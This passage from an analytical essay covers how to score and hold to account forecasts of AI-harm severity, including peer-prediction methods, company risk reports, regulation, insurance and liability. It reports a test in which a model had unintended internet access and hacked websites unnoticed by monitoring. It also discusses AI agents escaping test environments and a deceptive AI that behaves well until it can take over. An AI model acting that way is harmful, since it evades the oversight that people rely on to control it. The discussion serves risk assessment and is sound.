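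This works only if everyone starts with the same beliefs, updates them correctly and expects everyone else to be honest. The original method also needs a large group and answers that fall into categories. Lehmann illustrates the problem with categories using a 2019 study of energy prices by Zhou and colleagues. An expert who predicted that Australia's oil price would rise by 11% to 25% would have earned a high score, as would one who predicted 51% or more, but one who predicted 26% to 50% would have earned a negative score. Severity forecasts divided into ranges of deaths could produce similarly incoherent scores.

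In most trials of the truth serum, researchers didn't explain the scoring to participants and simply told them that honesty would earn them the most, which Lehmann calls "the intimidation method". It often works. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, and 47% when told that honest answers paid best. People who really had to donate gave 44%. But this tests the effect of telling people to be honest, and the results would probably be similar whatever formula the researchers used. When Gao and colleagues let people play a simpler peer-scoring game repeatedly and showed them the payoffs, the players quickly coordinated on false answers that paid better. People on a flat fee were more truthful.

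### A market that settles itself

In an ordinary prediction market, traders earn money if the event they bet on happens. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that pays traders based on its last forecast instead of the event.

Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns

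r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

where p is the forecast they found, q is the forecast they gave and r is the last one.

Suppose the market gives a 5% chance that an AI-enabled attack will kill more than 1,000 people, and Dana raises it to 10%. Dana earns 0.036 if the market closes at 12% and loses 0.024 if it closes at 4%. Someone who leaves the forecast at 5% earns nothing, so a group that repeats the same number makes no money. If Dana expects the market to close at 10% on average, Dana can expect to earn 0.021 by reporting 10%, but to lose 0.016 by exaggerating to 20%.

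Dana should expect the final forecast to be close to 10% on average if the last forecaster has seen everything Dana knew and a lot more besides. If Dana were second to last, a false report could mislead the last forecaster, which is why the final few get a flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under five assumptions:

- Forecasters are rational and don't mind risk.
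- They start with the same beliefs.
- Different evidence always leads to different forecasts, so that others can infer what someone has seen.
- Once the true answer is given, one person's evidence says nothing about another's.
- Nobody's evidence is extremely weak or extremely strong.

Ordinary prediction markets also need most of these assumptions, but they have an outcome that can correct traders when all of them are wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that if outcomes have a heavy tail, probabilities far out in it may be hard to obtain, and mistakes there could be catastrophic.

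*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises the concern that the last forecaster can greatly affect everyone's pay, although the random closing time makes this hard to exploit. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money version in which a random draw, weighted by the final price, determines the winning side and participants share what they know in a chat. *Evidence Markets* (2026) lets traders submit evidence as well as forecasts, but finds that the usual guarantees of honesty don't fully hold when the same people trade and check the evidence.

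The experimental results are hard to interpret. In a trial by Ahlstrom-Vij, self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones at estimating the share of black balls in an urn. But few participants passed a test on the rules, so they may have treated both markets the same way. In an earlier trial by Slamka and colleagues, with 78 people, self-resolving markets were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones and did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

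### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these methods can reward forecasters for sharing the same error. Suppose a certain kind of attack would kill 5 million people, but almost every forecaster relies on the same published model, which predicts 50,000. One team's median is 45,000 and the other's is 55,000. Both teams score very well under reciprocal scoring because their medians are close to each other, even though both are about a hundredth of the true number.

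Now suppose one forecaster, Erin, finds the error in the model and correctly concludes that 5 million would die. Erin expects the other team to say 50,000, so reporting 5 million would lower Erin's score. Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize, so the best report is a weighted average of what Erin believes and what Erin expects the other team to say. If Erin gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth, and the organiser measures the distance between forecasts in factors of ten, Erin's best report is about 160,000. The organiser therefore receives an estimate about 30 times too low and does not learn what Erin found.

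Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if each has only a 1% chance, the team misses it about 60% of the time. Even when one person finds it, the team's median forecast will hardly move unless that person persuades the others.

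Of the 19 proven forecasters who completed a survey after the pandemic tournament, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, by about 15% on average. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information it lacked. Seven of the 19 had used their own team's median to predict the other team's, even if they thought it was inaccurate.

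Shared evidence is probably a bigger problem for forecasts of severity than for forecasts of likelihood. Someone estimating how often AI agents escape their test environments can use incident reports, test results and experience at different companies, whose errors may partly cancel out. Someone estimating how many people an AI takeover would kill has no past cases and may have read the same few scenarios as everyone else. Ten forecasters who have read one scenario have roughly one piece of evidence between them, which violates the independence assumption behind self-resolving markets. Harms such as a toxic gas release are exceptions, because forecasters can learn about their severity from physical experiments.

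Forecasters who are good at predicting others' forecasts can still hold a very different view of severity. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts implied a much lower chance of extinction given an AI catastrophe than superforecasters as a whole did. Reciprocal scores can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

Karger and colleagues accept much of this in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They call scores based on other people's forecasts a "silver standard" and concede that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They reply that people already use judgements about extinction to set policy, usually without holding forecasters accountable for them. Reciprocal scoring gives feedback within days. They would also pair it with questions that resolve, so that an organiser can see how well the two kinds of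 score agree over one, two or three years. They predict, but do not show, that long-range forecasts will lose accuracy more slowly when forecasters get quick feedback from peers.

Lehmann agrees that the fair comparison for methods that score forecasters against one another is simply asking people, since these forecasts can't be scored against outcomes. In one study of unlikely events, Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people against a combined forecast made them more accurate than simply asking them did, and worked about as well as the Brier score. But Lehmann finds the evidence for these methods sparse and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

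Organisers can at least avoid hiding what people like Erin know by asking each forecaster for both their own estimate and their prediction of the other team's median, and using only the second to award prizes. A large gap between the two would show that a forecaster believes they know something others don't, and organisers could ask what it is. Forecasters would not be paid for the accuracy of their own estimates, but they would have less reason to distort them.

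### What the 23% meant

The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress. That figure was also a forecast of other people's judgements, because LEAP had asked panelists to predict how the panel would vote in 2030.

The blogger titotal pointed out that the report had confused three quantities: the probability of rapid progress, the share of panelists who will choose "rapid", and the probability, described in a footnote, that panelists will choose it. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common choice if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that "rapid" wins the vote is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%.

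To work out the share of votes, titotal imagines a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 would choose it otherwise. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the mean:

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 panelists, or 37%.

titotal gives 20 panelists, or 35%, but the inputs don't produce that result. If LEAP used absolute error, the best answer would be the median, which is 13 panelists, or 23%, rather than titotal's 11. The person's probability of rapid progress is also 23%, but this is a coincidence. The best answer would be 23% for any probability of rapid progress below one half, and 86% for any probability above it.

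We can also reverse the calculation to infer what someone believes about rapid progress from their answer. If they answered 23% under squared error, the inferred belief depends on how reliable they think the panel is.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress isn't rapid | Share choosing it if progress is rapid | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 23% |
| 10% | 90% | 16% |
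| 20% | 80% | 5% |
| 13 of 57 | 49 of 57 | 0.3% |

Few respondents are likely to have done this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it. Even with the report's wording corrected, nobody can tell which question each person answered.

Ezra Karger, the co-author who defended the question, gives the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Karger's point is that Bob's prediction of what his peers will say is still useful. titotal replies that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel, because someone who trusts the panel and someone who thinks it votes at random could both answer 50%. titotal would ask directly for the probability of rapid progress, then ask a separate question, which the institute can score, about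 how the panel will vote.

Asking directly matters even more for rare harms. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, 95% of a panel will call the worst AI harm of the period "catastrophic". If it doesn't, 5% will still use that word for a much smaller harm. The best prediction of the share voting "catastrophic" is 0.01 × 95% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.9%. If the chance of catastrophe doubled to 2%, the best prediction would rise only to 6.8%, because most of the expected votes would still come from people mislabelling a smaller harm.

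## Holding forecasters to account

Most people who forecast the severity of AI harms lose nothing if they are wrong. A tournament forecaster may miss a prize, but AI companies that call a risk "low" and campaigners who call the same risk enormous rarely have to defend those claims later. To hold either group to account, we first need a record of which parts of their forecasts have been tested against outcomes.

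### One forecast, part by part

Suppose that at the start of 2027, Grace and Henry forecast the damage from AI-enabled attacks on one country's power, water and telephone networks for each year to 2030. Both use a Pareto distribution for single attacks that cause damage above a threshold of $1 billion, with an exponent of 0.7 for Grace and 1.2 for Henry. Grace's tail is heavier because she expects attacks to spread through software that many utilities share.

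| Part | Grace | Henry | Evidence | When | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of an attack above $1 billion | 5% a year | 1% a year | Whether one happens | Every year | Three-person panel |
| Median damage, if one happens | $2.7 billion | $1.8 billion | Utilities' and insurers' accounts | Two years after the attack | Same panel |
| Tail: above $10 billion, if one happens | 20% | 6% | Same accounts | Same date | Same panel |
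| Tail: above $100 billion, if one happens | 4% | 0.4% | Same accounts | Same date | Same panel |
| Mechanism: it spreads through shared software | 70% | 40% | Forensic reports | One year after the attack | Independent engineers |
| Proxy: an attack cuts off 10,000 customers | 30% a year | 10% a year | Outage records | Every year | Utility regulator |

Outcomes will probably never show whether Grace's or Henry's forecast in the $100 billion row was better. Grace's numbers imply an attack that large about once in 500 years, and Henry's about once in 25,000. Nobody will learn whether 5% was the right probability for 2027 in particular, or how much damage the same attackers would have done without AI.

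Suppose no attack costs more than $1 billion in the first three years, though one in 2028 cuts off 40,000 homes. Then, in 2030, an attack costs $4 billion, and engineers find that the attackers used a stolen password at one utility and never reached the others. The entries below show how many times higher one forecaster's probability for what happened was than the other's.

| Part | After three quiet years | After the $4 billion attack |
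|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.1 to 1 for Henry | 4.4 to 1 for Grace |
| Median | Not tested | 1.4 to 1 for Grace |
| Tail: above $10 billion | Not tested | 1.2 to 1 for Henry |
| Tail: above $100 billion | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mechanism | Not tested | 2 to 1 for Henry |
| Proxy | 1.8 to 1 for Grace | 1.8 to 1 for Grace |

(The median row compares the densities that the two gave to $4 billion among attacks costing less than $10 billion. The proxy row leaves out 2030, because the same attack would otherwise count twice.)

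Grace comes out well ahead on likelihood, but the severity rows together favour her by only about 1.2 to 1, a difference that a single total would hide. She was also wrong about the mechanism that her heavy tail depended on. A reader should therefore trust her more about how often attacks happen and, if anything, slightly less about how bad the worst ones could be.

### What a score should cost

A tournament organiser could pay Grace and Henry every year for the likelihood and proxy rows, and hold back some of the prize money in case an attack makes it possible to score the others. After 2030, a combined forecast could reasonably give more weight to Grace's likelihoods, but one attack isn't enough evidence to give more weight to the tail of her forecast.

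Fining an AI company for a wrong forecast would be a mistake, because companies would respond by forecasting as little as possible. It makes more sense to penalise a company for publishing no forecast or leaving out evidence it had. If its forecasts keep turning out too low, outsiders should make the estimates used to decide whether it can release a model. Regulators should publish the forecast behind each rule and review the rule if the forecast scores badly. Nobody can make advocates publish numbers, but journalists can ask them for numbers and look up their earlier ones.

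It can be hard to tell whether a forecast was wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The model tester METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who changed their mind a lot after reading this estimate had made an earlier mistake. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR's team wouldn't have been surprised by a rate of 1.3. Given that uncertainty, the estimate is a reason to give Greenblatt's next forecast of research speed somewhat less weight. It has almost no bearing on a forecast of how many people an AI disaster would kill.

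### Company risk reports

AI companies have begun to publish assessments of the risks from their own models, mostly in words rather than numbers. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Even a catastrophe wouldn't prove that assessment wrong, since very unlikely events sometimes happen.

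Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is far more detailed. As Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic splits the main misalignment risks into the probability that a problem occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This nearly separates likelihood from severity, but Anthropic estimates the terms with phrases such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". One reader might take a "low" probability to mean 0.1% and "likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards prevent 95% of the harm, while another might take them to mean 5% and 60%. Their estimates of the risk would then differ by a factor of 400, even if they agreed on how large the harm would be.

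Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thought its arguments supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. A reader can't tell how much of the change, if any, concerns severity.

Where Anthropic did commit to a number, outsiders could challenge it within three months. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by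 a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic called exceeding 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the numerical threshold for the speed of research. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Nobody could have argued so precisely about the word "low". But Anthropic has no comparable number for the size of a harm.

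METR had been harsher about the February report, in which Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from automated research very low. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. The review illustrates why a correct conclusion alone shouldn't earn a forecaster full marks.

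### Who reviews the reviewers

The company under review still controls much of what outsiders can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions. They worked only from the company's internal report. METR had much better access for its later study of research speed, including internal data and interviews. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

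Anthropic withheld the details because it thought they could help other developers go faster. This is a fair concern, since publishing them might increase the risk under review. But without them, readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which would at least let someone other than Anthropic and its chosen reviewer check it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. These are strong objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker objections to its findings, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once.

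A deeper problem is that reviewers have little to check. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. One such claim would be "We give a 0.1% chance that the models in this report cause more than $1 billion of damage before our next report, and if they do, a 10% chance that the damage exceeds $50 billion."

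Some claims about safeguards can already be tested. Anthropic argued in its August report that it would probably catch a model attempting something catastrophic. Mowshowitz replies that in a test Anthropic ran, its AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases, and that Anthropic did not notice until a later review. This is direct evidence against relying heavily on the company's monitoring, though the hacks were far smaller than the harms the report covers.

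### What the law makes companies estimate

California's law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. It doesn't require them to give a probability or say how far a harm might exceed the legal threshold. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This ban probably encourages vagueness, because a prosecutor would find it much harder to prove "low" false than "0.1%".

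The European Union's voluntary code of practice asks developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. But it lets them use words instead of numbers for both, and one of its examples is "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. A developer can therefore comply without making an estimate that an outcome could prove wrong.

A company required to give numbers might also invent a precise figure, and readers might trust it more than they should. Publishing a range with the reasons for it would help. Asking every company about the same sizes of harm would also help, because an unusually low answer would stand out.

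### Premiums and capital

Premiums test an insurer's beliefs about severity only up to the policy's limit, though they may be a better test than reports because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Suppose an insurer covers attacks like those in Grace and Henry's forecast, but pays at most $1 billion for each. Ignoring smaller attacks, it should charge at least $50 million a year if it believes Grace and $10 million if it believes Henry. Both figures depend only on likelihood, because every attack above the threshold costs the insurer the same $1 billion. With a limit of $10 billion, the figures rise to about $216 million and $28 million, because they now also depend on conditional severity. A premium reflects the difference between a $10 billion attack and a $1 trillion one only if the insurer has agreed to cover losses above $10 billion.

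Insurers in the European Union must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer that covered all the damage would need about $27 billion under Grace's forecast and $1.8 billion under Henry's. A supervisor who has to choose between those figures must judge how severe the harm could be. But the rule doesn't cover losses rarer than once in 200 years, which include Grace's $100 billion attack. Insurers can also avoid having to estimate severity by excluding AI from their policies, as many are now considering.

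### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Courts normally make a company pay for harm after it occurs. That gives an AI developer too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cause many times more damage than it could pay for, or that would leave no working courts. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that arose from the same kind of risk.

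Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, none of which the developer expects to pay. The release also creates a 10% chance of a smaller accident, costing $50 million, through the same weakness. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected payment rises by 10% of that, or $1 billion, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. The developer then has a financial reason to fix the weakness before release.

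The award is proportional to a severity estimate that nobody can check. If the jury believes the catastrophe would have cost $1 trillion, the award falls to $1 billion, and each side will hire experts to argue for its preferred figure. Weil's defenders can reply that even a rough estimate could be an improvement, because the present system effectively sets the developer's cost for a catastrophe near zero, which is certainly too low.

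American law is a more immediate obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. That would limit the award in this example to about $450 million. Courts also usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop. And a developer may not have $10 billion, so Weil would add compulsory liability insurance, which brings back the problem of policy limits.

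The proposal works best when small accidents and catastrophes share a cause. If the most likely catastrophe is a takeover by an AI that behaves well until it can succeed, there may be no smaller accident to sue over. The proposal would also give developers a much stronger motive to settle small cases quietly.

### No reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to any use of these probabilities in public policy. They accept three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can use a reference class (a set of similar past events, such as the accident records that car insurers use), a reliable theory, or their own track record.

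They argue that all three fail for human extinction from AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Asteroids are an exception among extinction risks. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin world agriculture. There is no equivalent theory for AI. A forecaster's record doesn't help either, because being good at predicting elections doesn't demonstrate skill at predicting extinction.

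Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's track record can't reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the first would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

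Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which events happen obscures the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, as people do in a tournament, the logarithmic score would need roughly 130,000 questions, or about 1,300 if every question had a true probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions to detect. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 independent harms expects ten of them to happen, but if each really has a one in a million chance, almost certainly none will. Organisers can therefore detect exaggeration by asking enough questions about rare events. They still can't show that a forecaster who doesn't exaggerate on other topics also doesn't exaggerate about AI, so that part of the objection stands.

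The strongest reply is that a government can't avoid acting on some view of the risk. Suppose spare transformers costing $50 million a year would prevent half of all attacks above $100 billion. On Grace's forecast, they would save at least $100 million a year on average, and on Henry's, about $12 million. A government that rejects both forecasts as unreliable still has to decide whether to buy the transformers. A reader of the essay made a similar point about its claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how anyone could know this.

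Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof isn't equal, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a guess doesn't meet that standard. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Their argument is persuasive against banning open AI models on the basis of a survey average, but much less so against buying electrical transformers, since that restricts nobody and engineers can study the mechanism in dispute.

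### Does the objection hit severity harder?

Forecasters probably can't be held to account for severity forecasts about extinction. Years without a catastrophe are at least weak evidence about how likely one is, but not about how severe it would be. Past disasters are a poor guide to how many people would survive an AI takeover, because an AI that had taken control might actively prevent people from recovering, which no earthquake or epidemic does.

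For damage to infrastructure, the objection applies more strongly to forecasts of likelihood than to forecasts of severity. Few AI-enabled attacks on power grids have been recorded, but there have been many blackouts, and a hospital without electricity faces much the same problems whether a hacker or a storm caused the outage. The blackout of August 2003 left about 50 million people in North America without power, and an official task force put the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the Texas freeze and blackouts of February 2021 cost $80 billion to $130 billion. Grace and Henry could use such cases to estimate the cost of an outage of a given size and length.

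The reference class stops being useful where AI changes how far the damage spreads. Attackers could wait for the coldest week of the year, hit several regions at once or break the systems that repair crews depend on. The score sheet therefore has a separate row for the mechanism.

### Vagueness, exaggeration and warnings that work

Anyone whose forecasts have consequences has a reason to make them hard to score. A regulator could make vague words less appealing by publishing how it will interpret each one, such as "low" to mean at most a 1% chance, and scoring companies on that interpretation unless they give their own number. A company that meant one in a million would then have a reason to say so.

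Exaggeration is harder to deter. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring encourages it. They think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic score penalizes a mistaken zero so heavily. But the best report is the average of the range. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should report about 5%, because that is their overall probability of the event.

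Unaccountable forecasts are a larger danger outside tournaments. A campaigner can claim that an AI-enabled attack would kill millions, and a company can claim that it would kill a few dozen, and neither will face a penalty in a year without an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on overestimates, because people use high estimates to argue for restrictions, but scoring has to detect underestimates too. Asking the campaigner and the company about attacks of intermediate size, and about how an attack would spread, at least produces forecasts that could be proved wrong sooner.

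A good warning can also lower the score of the forecaster who gave it. Suppose Grace is right that the chance of an attack costing more than $1 billion is 5% a year, and her warning leads the government to pay for defences that cut it to 1%. After ten years without such an attack, the likelihood row favours Henry by about 1.5 to 1. If the government also bought spare transformers, an attack that would have cost $20 billion might cost $4 billion, and the tail of Grace's forecast would look too heavy as well.

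Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why this problem is worse for AI than for asteroids. We can estimate how often asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody did anything, and then estimate how much a defence would help. AI has no such baseline, because people build the danger and the safeguards together, and a company that wants a useful product has to make it somewhat controllable anyway.

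Grace can partly protect herself by giving two forecasts in advance, one for the defences that exist and one for the defences she recommends. Only the forecast that matches what the government does will be scored. But if some utilities adopt the recommended defences and others don't, comparing them gives evidence about the other forecast, particularly if the order of adoption was random or set by a waiting list.

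People still argue about whether the Year 2000 computer bug was a serious threat. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong. Some concluded that the repairs had worked. Others pointed out that countries that had done much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. If someone had written down a forecast in 1998 for both repaired and unrepaired systems, both sides could have compared it with what happened.
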